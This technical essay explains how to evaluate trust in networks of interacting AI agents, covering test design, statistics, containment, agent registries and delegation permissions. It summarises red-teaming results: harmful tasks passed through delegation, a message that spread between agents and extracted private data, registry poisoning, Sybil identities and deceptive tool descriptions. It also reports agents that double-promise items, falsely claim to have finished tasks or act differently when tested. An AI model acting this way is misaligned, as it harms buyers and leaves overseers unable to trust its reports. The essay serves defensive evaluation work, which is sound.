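# Evaluating and reporting trust across networks of interacting AI agents

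## Designing a test of the whole network

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through software tools and reacts to what it observes. Agents with different owners can form a network in which they find one another, delegate tasks, exchange information and pay for services. A delegated task passes through six stages: registration (an agent joins a directory), discovery (another agent finds it there), authorisation (it receives permission to act), collaboration (the agents share information and do the work), audit (someone checks the records) and settlement (the agents pay and update their records). Trusting a network with a task means relying on all six.

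Agents that are safe individually can fail together, because some failures arise from their interaction and take several rounds to develop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against testing each agent alone and admitting the ones that pass, although this would be the cheapest way to test a network.

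### Why passing agents do not make a passing network

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 49 harmful tasks, first directly and then through delegation. In the delegated version, a lead agent received the task and could pass instructions to a subordinate agent running on the same model. The subordinate saw only those instructions.

| Model | Complied in full when asked directly | Subordinate carried out its instruction in full |
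|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

Delegation raised the figure for four models and lowered it for two, so no fixed adjustment converts single-agent results into network results. GPT-5's lead agent passed on an openly harmful instruction in only 2% of tasks, since it usually rewrote the request first, yet the subordinate carried out 37% in full. Ying and colleagues conclude that the rewriting often left the harm in place. That is plausible, but the measure counts any instruction the subordinate completed, so some of the 37% may be requests that rewriting had made harmless. The delegated version also put the lead agent under pressure to perform, so delegation itself may not explain all of the difference from the direct version.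 The samples are also small, and Claude's decrease was from ten tasks to two.

Other failures have no single-agent version. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy and sell for their users. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tested tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. The total rose to 107 when the agents had sales targets and deadlines. Each negotiation can look reasonable by itself. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports an attack on an internal platform with more than 100 permanently running agents, in which one malicious message passed through all six agents in the test group and drew private data from each. This case study gives no failure rate, but nobody could have found this failure by questioning the six agents separately.

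Few evaluations test whether a network makes an attack worse. The survey *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security. Twenty-one of these tested an attack that would also make sense against a single agent, but only six ran that comparison. The other fifteen show that an attack works on a network, but not that the network made it worse. A whole-network test should therefore also run the attack against a single agent wherever the task allows.

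### The procedure, from the decision to combined attacks

The design of a test should start with the decision that its result will inform. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its purchasing agent hire translation agents run by other firms and pay up to €500 a job without asking. That decision determines what counts as a failure, such as paying the wrong party or paying for a translation that never arrives, and how often the company can tolerate one. The company should write both down before the first run, or it will be tempted to fit the threshold to the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the predecessor of the report by Reid and colleagues, makes the same point that a measurement valid for one use may be worthless for another.

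The next design choice is which rules bind the parties. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules. In an open environment, no one vouches for the other party. The company could hire agents from a vetted marketplace or from an open registry, a directory where agents list their identity and skills. Passing the test with agents from the marketplace is weak evidence that the network would pass with agents from the registry.

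The plan should describe the attacker just as plainly. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions. An external attacker controls content outside the network, such as a web page that a translation agent reads. A user-level attacker sends orders through the normal interface. A member attacker runs one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls a shared component such as the registry or the payment service. The plan should also specify what the attacker can change, how long it can keep trying, and whose interests the test is meant to protect. An assumption such as "up to 10% of agents are malicious" is not enough in an open network, where one party may be able to change the percentage by registering as many identities as it likes.

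The tester then builds one complete delegated task. Translation agents register, and the purchasing agent finds one, receives authority to spend, hands over the text, gets the work back, leaves an audit trail and pays. Most published tests cover less. Membership was fixed in advance in 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, so those evaluations did not test admission. Real protocol software is preferable to a mock-up, and it can run without connecting to outside systems. The testbed in *NostrAgent* (2026), a proposal for agent identity and delegation, consists of six software containers with three message relays, two payment nodes and a private Bitcoin network, and each benchmark ran 100 times. The agents should have the same prompts, tools and memory in the test as they will have in use.

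Clean runs, with no attacker present, provide the baseline failure rate, which can be well above zero. In the three markets that Wang and colleagues ran for 30 simulated days under ordinary instructions, between about 32% and 54% of agreed deals went through with at least one safety failure. Without that baseline, a tester would blame an attacker for failures that the agents produce on their own. Wang and colleagues also saved each market on day 30 and started every later condition from a copy, with the same 20 agents under test. Because the clean and altered runs share the same history, different starting conditions cannot explain the difference between their results.

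After the clean runs, the tester introduces one attack at one stage and keeps everything else the same. Repeating the test with the attack at different strengths is useful because the effect can depend on strength, which a test at a single strength would miss. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) tests a protocol that agents use to pay for online services. In its attack on discovery, agents chose the attacker's services in 27.5% of decisions when the attacker had one false identity and in 60.2% when it had five.

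Combined attacks come last, and they matter because a defence that closes one route may leave another open. The number of runs grows quickly. One attack at each of six stages gives six single conditions and 15 pairs, which with the clean condition makes 22 conditions, or 4,400 runs at 200 per condition. Testing all 64 possible combinations would take 12,800 runs. Stopping at pairs is sensible unless the attacker's stated powers suggest a particular longer chain. The tester looks for any increase in the failure rate beyond the sum of the separate increases. If a poisoned registry adds 27 percentage points, a forged audit record adds 5, and the two together add 45, then 13 points come from the combination, and neither single test would have revealed them.

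### Simulated, sandboxed and live counterparties

Simulated counterparties, which the tester builds, are inexpensive to run and repeatable. The tester can attack them without harming anyone and knows the truth about every transaction. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) used simulated restaurants and customers to test fake credentials, psychological persuasion and planted instructions under both high and low competition. The weakness of simulated counterparties is that they behave as the tester imagined. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible ones, possibly including further copies of the organisation's own agent, but concede that this has less validity than joint testing. Copies are a particularly doubtful choice because they share the blind spots of the agent under test.

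In a sandbox, the partners bring their real agents into an isolated shared environment. This removes most of the guesswork about how counterparties behave, but it requires an agreement between the partners, which isn't possible in an open network. Live counterparties have a history that the other two options lack. The agents on the Microsoft platform, for example, had accumulated weeks of conversations, relationships and reputation before the attacks began. But testers cannot return a live network to an earlier state to repeat a test, and a successful attack on it does real damage.

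It is hard to tell how much the setting affects the results. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to planted instructions in its simulated market, whereas even frontier models such as GPT-5 struggled on the network platform. Because the models differ as well as the settings, this contrast only suggests that the setting matters. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor that grows with doubt about the simulation. With a factor of five, a 2% failure rate in simulation becomes a planning figure of 10%. The factor is a judgement, so a report should state it next to the measured rate.

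The same work recommends moving from simulation to a sandbox, then to a limited pilot, then to monitored deployment, and investigating any discrepancy before the next step. A sandbox with partners' real agents is the best choice for testing attack conditions if the partners agree, and simulation can cover the many combinations. Live pilots are suitable for clean runs.

### Measuring propagation

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent networks, argues from existing literature that a local error spreads when one agent's output becomes another agent's instruction, evidence, memory or reason to pay.

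Suppose settlement, the payment and record-keeping at the end of a task, fails in 4% of clean runs and in 31% of runs with a poisoned registry. The attack raises the failure rate by 27 percentage points. With 200 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 20 to 34 points.

That average combines how often the attack reaches a task with its effect on the tasks it reaches. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) measures these separately in networks where each agent decides where to send the work next. It reports how often the malicious agent received the task and, among those tasks, the share that succeeded without an attacker but failed with one. If the purchasing agent picks the poisoned entry in 60% of runs and the other runs are unaffected, 27 points overall corresponds to 45 points among the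 exposed runs. A better discovery filter would lower the 60%, but lowering the 45 points requires better checks at later steps.

Some tasks will succeed in one run and fail in the next even without an attacker. If every task succeeds with probability 0.9, this will happen to about 9% of tasks. A test that counts tasks flipping from success to failure therefore needs a second set of clean runs to measure this background rate.

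A network's own records are also most misleading at the end of the chain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that an error at discovery can pass downstream until later stages execute and record payments that are valid under those stages' rules but unrelated to what the buyer wanted. Wang and colleagues measured something similar. When they told the tested agents to exploit other traders, the share of agreed deals that the platform recorded as completed fell only from 86% to 83%, while the share of the tested sellers' deals completed with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. A test that counted every completed payment as a success would have detected almost none of this increase.

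To see where a failure stops, Wang and colleagues follow each one through five steps: an agent considers it, the agent attempts it, it reaches another participant, that participant acts on it, and the harmful outcome occurs. In their clean market run on GPT-5.5, 141 of the 143 double promises that reached a buyer led to the harmful outcome. Unsupported claims about reputation reached other agents in all three clean markets, but no recipient acted on them.

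A trace like this shows the order of events, which is weak evidence of cause. Yang and colleagues ask for controlled replay or ablation, which means rerunning the case with the suspected link removed. In the example, the tester repeats failed runs several times with the honest registry entry restored and everything else unchanged. If settlement still fails as often, the registry did not cause the failures.

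### When stage pass rates may be multiplied

Multiplying pass rates from separate tests of the six stages does not reliably give the pass rate of the whole network. Six stages at 95% each would give 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, but this product is correct only if each rate is conditional on the earlier stages having passed. Discovery must be measured among runs that passed registration, authorisation among runs that passed both, and so on to settlement. Isolated tests do not produce such rates, because they feed each stage clean input, whereas in a network each stage gets whatever the previous one let through.

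*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) multiplies success rates along a delegation chain, assuming that failures are independent, which it describes as an idealisation. As a fallback, it uses an upper bound that holds even when failures are dependent: the chain's failure rate is at most the sum of the failure rates of its stages. For six stages that each fail 5% of the time, the bound is 30%, compared with 26.5% if failures are independent. Both calculations need failure rates measured in the full workflow under the same attack condition. They can be wrong if they use a stage's 5% failure rate on clean input when that stage fails 40% of the time behind a poisoned registry.

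Conditional rates for later stages are based on fewer runs. If 200 runs start and 5% drop out at each stage, only about 155 reach settlement, so the interval for settlement should use 155 as its sample size.

### How many runs

Suppose 180 of 200 runs pass. The observed rate is 90%, and the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that behaves well near 0% and 100%, gives the range of true rates that fit this result. With pass rate *p*, *n* runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

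$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

which here comes to about 85% and 93%. A company that requires 90% cannot tell from this test whether it has it.

Even a perfect test record doesn't rule out failures. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 runs is (1 − *f*)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports 100 rejections in 100 attempts for several attacks on delegation, which by the same calculation is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. For another attack it reports five rejections in five attempts, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 45%. But many of those rejections come from cryptographic signature checks, and fixed code that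 rejects a forged signature once will reject the same forgery every time. A hundred repeats of one input are then close to a single observation, so confidence has to come from the cryptography and from varying the attack.

Comparing conditions requires a separate sample-size calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 31%, a test needs about 30 runs per condition. Detecting a rise from 4% to 9% with the same probability takes about 380 runs per condition.

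All these figures assume independent runs, but agents that share a market are not independent. If 200 tasks come from ten markets with 20 tasks each, and outcomes within a market have a correlation of just 0.1, they provide about as much information as 69 independent tasks, and the interval around 90% widens to roughly 81% to 95%. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) notes that simulations of agent markets typically report few independent runs because running the models is expensive. BazaarBench has one run for each of its 45 combinations of market, model and instructions. Wang and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling agents within those runs, which cannot show how much results would vary if the same market were run again.

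More clean repetitions are in any case a poor way to find rare failures. Stress and deliberate attack turn them up sooner.

### Unstable results, unreliable graders and moving versions

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial and fail across the runs. (When they put 84 recorded passes through four separate checks, only 22.6% cleared them all.) These were single agents, and a network adds the variation of every counterparty, so the design needs repeats of the same task as well as a wide choice of tasks. A task with a 90% chance of passing once has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, and the lower figure is the relevant one for a company that will place the same kind of order every day.

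Many tests use a language model as the grader, and graders make mistakes. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. If the true failure rates are 4% without the attack and 31% with it, the measured rates will be 8.4% and 31.4%. The measured baseline is more than double the true one, and the measured effect of the attack is 23 points instead of 27. A tester who knows both error rates can correct a measured rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For 8.4%, this gives 4%.

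To measure those error rates, people have to label samples of clean and attacked runs separately by hand, because an attack that deceives the agents may also deceive the judge. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that falsely claim to have finished a task, in which no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident wording was one of the things that misled the judges. Reid and colleagues add that a judge and an agent may err in the same direction. Testers should use records instead of a judge where the records can settle the question. Wang and colleagues check ownership, condition and double promises against the market's inventory and transaction records once a failure has reached another participant, and use a language-model judge only for matters such as messages and reputation claims.

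The system under test may change during the test. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* treats an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool as, in effect, a different agent. Yang and colleagues ask testers to record the model specification, execution settings, state of the environment and grader version for every run. Testers can also repeat a small fixed set of tasks every day to detect silent model updates, and shuffle clean and attacked runs together so that an update affects both alike. If all the clean runs take place in the first week and all the attacks in the second, an update between them will look like an effect of the attack.

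Test results can also become outdated even if the agents don't change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of rivals, but six months later competes with dozens, whose strategies have adapted. A report should therefore date each result and list the changes that would invalidate it.

### Containment

In 2026 several evaluations of AI agents, including some run by OpenAI and Anthropic, reached the systems of real organisations. This risk is high when testing a whole network, because the test gives agents tools, money and people to contact, and deliberately introduces an attacker.

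Containment must hold even if every agent inside works against it. The test network should have no route to the outside, since an instruction to stay inside or a list of forbidden addresses is not enough. It should use play money and credentials that give no access to real systems, and the monitoring and the off-switch should be out of the agents' reach. Shutting down a lead agent should also shut down every agent it has started, which may otherwise keep running unobserved.

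Hard limits on actions and spending can stop an attack when other defenses fail. On the Microsoft platform, the malicious message circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

This setup should itself be tested before the first attack condition. Reid and colleagues describe one such test, in which human testers take the place of the agent's model and try to break out using the tools it would have. Testers should repeat it whenever a model or tool changes. Some questions can only be answered on the public internet, as with the single *NostrAgent* test that published to five public relays. These need a separate plan, with harmless content, no attacker, and the consent of whoever runs the affected systems.

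## Testing registration and discovery

In the translation example, the purchasing agent can only hire agents listed in the registry it searches. A false entry in that registry can do harm at every later stage. To test registration and discovery, the tester submits false entries, counts how many the registry accepts, and counts how often the purchasing agent chooses one.

### What the registries prove

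Certificate-based registries build on the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names such as example.com. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a working draft valid until 15 October 2026, describes one such registry. To register an agent, its operator submits a domain name, a version number, at least one address where the agent takes requests, and a request for a certificate. The registry checks that the operator controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a given value into its DNS records. It then issues a certificate, a signed file linking a name to a cryptographic key, for that version of the agent. Another certificate, from a public authority, covers the domain. Finally, the registry adds the registration to a public log whose structure reveals any later alteration.

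Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, divide registration and discovery among three layers. A root keeps the list of approved registries, the registries admit agents, and resolvers copy the registries' entries and answer searches. An agent from abc.com that registers under the suffix atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn, so its name shows which registry admitted it. The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 to answer a search. Zhang and colleagues report no tests of the prototype under attack, so it is unknown how well it keeps impostors out.

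Blockchain registries need no authority to approve entries. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) propose three registries for Ethereum and compatible blockchains: one for identities, one for client feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can create an identity. The identity is a numbered, transferable token that points to a registration file, where the owner describes the agent and lists its services. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity registry's events on three blockchains. The events include registrations, transfers and changes to the file address or other data, but no expiry or revocation. In May 2026, the registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of these blockchains.

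| | Agent Name Service | Three-layer architecture | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What registration proves | Control of a domain | Control of a domain or other identifier, under an approved registry | Control of a blockchain account |
| Legal identity of the owner | Optional | Possible through a review of the organisation | Unproved |
| Capabilities | As the operator declares them | Registry checks and standardises the operator's description, without a trial of the agent | As the owner declares them |
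| Software actually running | Unproved, though the log shows the declared version | Unproved, though the registry records the version | Unproved |
| End of an identity | Expiry or revocation | Expiry or revocation, and the root can withdraw a whole registry | No expiry or revocation among the recorded events |

None of these registries shows that an agent can do its job. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe output or misuse its tools.

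### Impersonation and ownership

Impersonation is the obvious attack on proof of control. Testers measure how often it succeeds by the false admission rate, the share of false applications that the registry accepts. They can apply for a domain that belongs to someone else, reuse an old answer to a challenge, or sign with the wrong key, and correct software will reject every such attempt.

Look-alike names are harder to catch. Courtney and colleagues motivate their design with a payment agent deciding whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, when an attacker may have obtained a valid certificate for a similar domain. Yet their registry's minimum check would admit this attacker, who does control the look-alike domain. Applicants can add a legal entity identifier (a code for a company) or a certificate that names a verified organisation, but neither is compulsory. The tester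 should therefore also submit one company's identifier from another company's domain.

Each kind of attack needs its own false admission rate. If a tester submits 90 forged proofs and 10 look-alikes, and only the look-alikes get in, the overall rate is 10% even though every look-alike succeeded.

ERC-8004 lets applicants choose their own names, so anyone can register under the name of a well-known translation company. A false admission rate is therefore meaningful only for the directory or marketplace that filters the entries before buyers see them.

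The party that controls an agent's name may not be the one running the agent. In the Agent Name Service, the provider field names whoever controls the domain, which may be a platform that registers agents for its customers. Blockchain accounts can also handle identities for others. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. A large batch from one account may therefore have many owners. One owner can also use many accounts to create Sybil identities, which a single party controls but presents as independent. To test for these, the tester can register 50 agents through 50 separate accounts and count how many the directory links to one owner.

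### Exaggerated capabilities

Operators have an incentive to exaggerate what their agents can do. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent describes itself in a file called an agent card. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) distinguishes ten ways of manipulating these cards and proposes an automatic checker that examines a card before anyone calls the agent. It also uses human-labeled cards as a standard for judging such a checker. The checker can find suspicious text, but it can't verify a plausible claim.

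Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, would have outside providers examine an agent's token, media content, contract code, web application and wallet. These checks don't test whether a translation agent translates well. Only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results.

The more direct check is to test the agent on sample work. Suppose honest translation agents get 95% of documents right, while exaggerating ones claim 95% but get only 80% right. If the registry sets 20 trial documents and requires 18 correct, it will admit 92% of the honest agents and 21% of the exaggerating ones. With 60 documents and a pass mark of 54, it will admit 97% of the honest agents and 3% of the exaggerating ones. A report on verification accuracy needs both admission rates, because a registry could admit every honest agent by admitting everyone.

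An agent might recognise a trial and take more care than usual, or its operator might secretly send the trial documents to a better translator. Some trial documents should therefore arrive as ordinary paid orders from unfamiliar buyers.

The operator could also change the model after passing. Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and a new registration whenever the software changes, but a reader of the log can verify only which version the operator declared. They leave proving which software is actually running to future work.

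### How many registered agents exist in practice

Xiong and colleagues give the most detailed count of an open registry's contents. They collected the ERC-8004 events on each blockchain from its launch in late January or early February 2026 to 13 May. They replayed the updates to find each agent's current file address, then fetched the file once at the end of the period. A file counted as valid only if its type field exactly matched the identifier in the standard.

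| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No address for a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file with at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The researchers counted the endpoints that the files declare and did not contact them, although the paper's abstract describes the agents in the last row as having a "live" service endpoint. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of agents that had both a valid file and a working endpoint when the study ended. Including services declared in invalid files raises the figures only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%, so the strict definition of a valid file makes little difference.

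Across the three blockchains, roughly 12,000 of 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file and declared a service. The other entries may be honest, since reserving an identity before building the agent is legitimate, but they make the number of registrations a poor measure of the number of agents. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 48% of the identities. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 77% used one of the same 50 texts.

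*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) also found many visible identities but limited metadata and few exposed services. However, the percentages may not hold elsewhere, since *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found registered identities on 26 networks.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single test of whether an agent is live, so that every directory applies the same one. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) describes one such test. The agent declares a web address for health checks. If it misses a scheduled status report, a server can send a request to that address, and a success code indicates that the agent is running. This only works for agents that accept incoming connections, so a tester should count agents behind a firewall as unknown rather than dead. A success code shows only that something answered, so it is best to report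 three counts: agents that declare a service, agents that answer a probe, and agents that complete a small task.

### Why a good check can admit mostly false entries

When few entries are genuine, even an accurate check can accept more false entries than genuine ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 entries are genuine, meaning that the agent is who and what it claims to be. That is close to the 4% of entries on BNB Smart Chain that have a valid file and a declared service, although declaring a service doesn't make an agent genuine. A check that accepts 95% of genuine entries and 5% of false ones would accept 38 genuine entries and 48 false ones, so only 44% of the accepted entries would be genuine.

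In general, if *b* is the share of genuine entries before the check, *a* the share of genuine entries it accepts, and *f* the share of false entries it accepts, then

$$\text{genuine share after the check} = \frac{ab}{ab + f(1-b)}$$

The phrase "false admission rate" can therefore mislead. The check admits 5% of false entries, but 56% of the entries it admits are false. A buyer cares more about the 56%, which depends on the share of applicants to the registry who are genuine as well as on the check. In a vetted marketplace where 80% of applicants are genuine, almost 99% of the entries admitted by the same check would be genuine.

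The mix of entries in the test matters for the same reason. Testers often use equal numbers of genuine and false entries because it is efficient. In such a test, 95% of the admitted entries would be genuine. To predict what buyers will see, testers have to recalculate using the actual registry's share of genuine entries. That share is usually uncertain, so a report should give the result for several plausible values.

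For 90% of the admitted entries in the example to be genuine, the check could accept only about 0.4% of false entries. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 680 false applications, all rejected. Adding a second check may be easier. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 36 genuine entries and 2 false ones remain, so 94% are genuine. But if both checks rely on the same misleading description, false entries that get past one will probably get past the other, and most of this improvement disappears.

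### Renewal, changes and revocation

An entry that was correct at registration can become dangerous later, for example when an attacker steals the agent's key or takes over its domain. The metric is revocation time, measured from the first report of the problem until the last buyer stops accepting the agent. The registry's processing time is only part of this.

Courtney and colleagues aim for a revoked certificate to appear in the relevant revocation list or status service in less than five minutes, and for monitors to notice a changed DNS record in less than 24 hours. These are design targets, not measured results. If an attacker redirected a translation agent's DNS record to a malicious agent card, the change could go unnoticed for almost a day. Several monitors would then have to report it, and the registry would have to confirm it before telling search services to hide the agent.

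Stored copies add further delay. If a resolver updates its copy of the registry every hour and buyers store search results for another hour, an agent can remain available for up to two hours after the registry revokes it. A company that places ten €500 orders an hour with it could lose €10,000 in that time. The tester should revoke a test agent, have buyers in different places try to hire it every minute, and report the longest delay as well as the median.

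Several features of the Agent Name Service deserve their own test runs:

- An agent can supply a receipt with its card so that buyers can verify its registration without contacting the log. The receipt proves that the registration took place, but not that it is still in force.
- If the log is unreachable, buyers fall back on checks of certificates and DNS records. An attacker might therefore try to block access to the log.
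- An old version stays active after a new one appears, because the registry sets no retirement date. Buyers may go on hiring a version with a known flaw.

Expiry is a slower protection. The registry rechecks domain control at each renewal, but the sample registration in the draft lasts seven months. A buyer who checked only the expiry date could accept a compromised agent for most of that period.

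Fast removal also creates the risk that a competitor will file false reports to get an honest agent hidden. To limit this risk, Courtney and colleagues require several monitors to agree, and they make the first step, hiding the agent from search, reversible. Testers should report the share of honest agents hidden or removed after false reports alongside the time until revocation, because a registry could achieve a short time by removing every agent that receives a complaint.

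Ownership can also change without any theft. If someone else takes over a domain, the Agent Name Service must revoke the previous registration once it detects the change. When an ERC-8004 identity token is sold, the transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the agent keeps its number and the feedback recorded under it. An owner can also rewrite an agent's registration file without leaving a trace on the blockchain if the file is on an ordinary web server, as it is for 27% of agents on Base.

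Revoking an identity doesn't necessarily cancel permissions the agent already holds, which need a separate test.

### Query, ranking and selection

Discovery begins when the purchasing agent sends a query, such as a request for a German-to-French legal translator. An attacker may answer in the registry's place. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an agent that looks for an email summariser and receives a forged response containing a malicious agent. The metric is the share of forged responses that the purchasing agent accepts.

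The registry or resolver then ranks the matching entries and returns a shortlist. An attacker with enough false entries can fill it. *ToolFlood* (2026), which studies how agents choose software tools, measures how often the attacker's entries fill the whole shortlist. When they do, the agent cannot choose a genuine tool, however carefully it reads the descriptions. If the agent always picks something, the wrong-selection rate (the share of queries in which it picks a false entry) is therefore at least as high as the share of queries with a fully captured shortlist. Reporting both rates shows whether the ranking or the final choice needs fixing.

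Manipulated descriptions can also affect which tool the agent finally selects. *ToolTweak* (2025) lets the attacker change only a tool's name and description, and measures how often the agent selects that tool. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) used a language model to write descriptions for malicious tools that imitate genuine ones. Agents chose the malicious tool in 83% of cases on average, and in up to 92% when the agent ran on GPT-5. An earlier method that reworded descriptions by fixed rules reached 51% at most. An agent choosing at random between two near-identical tools would pick the malicious one about half the time, so the earlier method may have added little beyond the effect of copying.

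These results come from tests of tools, not independent agents. Agent cards also contain free text that a language model reads before choosing an agent, so a similar effect is likely, though its size could differ. In the experiment on paid services described earlier, five false identities raised the attacker's share of choices to 60%, which suggests that the problem extends beyond tools.

Screening the descriptions may not help much. Dai and colleagues ran their descriptions through several malware detectors, and the best flagged only 4.25%. Human participants found them less suspicious than the other malicious descriptions in the study, so asking a person to approve each choice based on its description is a weak safeguard.

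*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a useful way to test agent cards. It gave two language models 106 requests to book flights and changed one feature of a card at a time. Four separate trials tripled the length of the agent's name, repeated its description three times, compared positive and negative wording, and compared two descriptions that were closer in tone. With only 106 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test could miss a small effect.

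The tester needs clean runs here too, because an agent choosing at random among the 86 admitted entries in the example would pick a false one 56% of the time, even without manipulated wording. In these runs, the tester should give every candidate the same neutral description and shuffle the list.

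## Testing authorisation and delegation

Once the purchasing agent has chosen a translation agent, it has to give that agent enough authority to do the job. The translation agent may pass some of this authority on, for example to an agent that checks legal terms. A test at this stage should show whether any agent in the chain can do more than the company allowed, and whether the agents use their authority for the job the company intended.

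### Permissions and chains

A delegated permission is a signed record of the actions the holder may take, the resources it may use, how much it may spend, when the permission ends, and how many more times agents may pass it on. The translation agent's permission might last until Friday and allow it to share one contract with subcontractors, spend up to $300 on them, and delegate once.

When the subcontractor asks for the contract, the document server has to check every permission between that agent and the company. In *NostrAgent*, the verifier starts from the last permission and works back to the first, with seven checks at each link:

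- The capabilities, resources and actions are each a subset of those in the previous permission (three checks).
- The chain is no longer than allowed.
- The permission ends no later than the previous one.
- The agent that issued the permission is the one that received the previous one.
- The chain contains no loops.

The verifier needs only the signed records for this, so it doesn't have to contact the company. Checking a chain of four links took about 0.06 milliseconds.

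The subset checks enforce attenuation, the rule that authority may only stay equal or shrink each time an agent passes it on. If $S_0$ is the scope of the company's original grant and $S_i$ is the scope after $i$ further handovers, then

$$S_n \subseteq S_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_1 \subseteq S_0$$

Limits such as expiry times follow the same rule, with ≤ in place of ⊆.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reaches the same result by calculation. The infrastructure sets each agent's scope to the overlap between its parent's scope and the scope of its own role, so an agent cannot claim more. It also tracks running totals for the whole session, including computing costs and irreversible effects.

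### What link-by-link checks miss

Authority can grow along a delegation chain even when every permission passes its check. In *NostrAgent*, an empty list of resources or actions means "no restriction", so the company doesn't have to list every resource in its first grant. Suppose the company limits the purchasing agent to the contracts folder, the purchasing agent issues the translation agent a permission with an empty resource list, and the translation agent then grants access to the payroll folder. Each permission passes the check against the one before it, but the last one exceeds the company's limit. *NostrAgent* discloses this gap and recommends filling in the list at every link. A verifier could also close the gap by comparing every permission with the company's original limit.

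The seven checks can also miss an agent granting more than its budget, because none of them adds up grants to different agents. Suppose the company gives the purchasing agent $5,000 for a large project, and the purchasing agent grants $4,500 to one translation agent and $800 to another. Each grant is below $5,000, but together they total $5,300. A verifier cannot detect this from either chain, because each chain leads from one translation agent up to the company and leaves out the other grant.

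The missing rule concerns the sum. If agent *A* has a budget of $B_A$, spends $c_A$ itself, and gives budgets $B_1, \dots, B_k$ to other agents, then it must keep to

$$c_A + \sum_{i=1}^{k} B_i \le B_A$$

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule keeps total spending within the original budget, provided that no agent's own spending exceeds its budget. An agent that delegates to nobody stays within its budget by assumption. When an agent delegates, it and the agents below it spend at most its own costs plus the budgets it gave out, and the rule keeps that sum within its budget. Repeating the argument up the tree shows that total spending stays within the company's $5,000.

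A company can enforce the rule by dividing the money in advance, but then one agent may run out while another has money left over. Alternatively, every payment can draw from a shared ledger. Grants that add up to $5,300 are then harmless, although the last agent to spend may find less than it was promised. Verifiers also have to contact the ledger for each payment, so they can no longer work offline.

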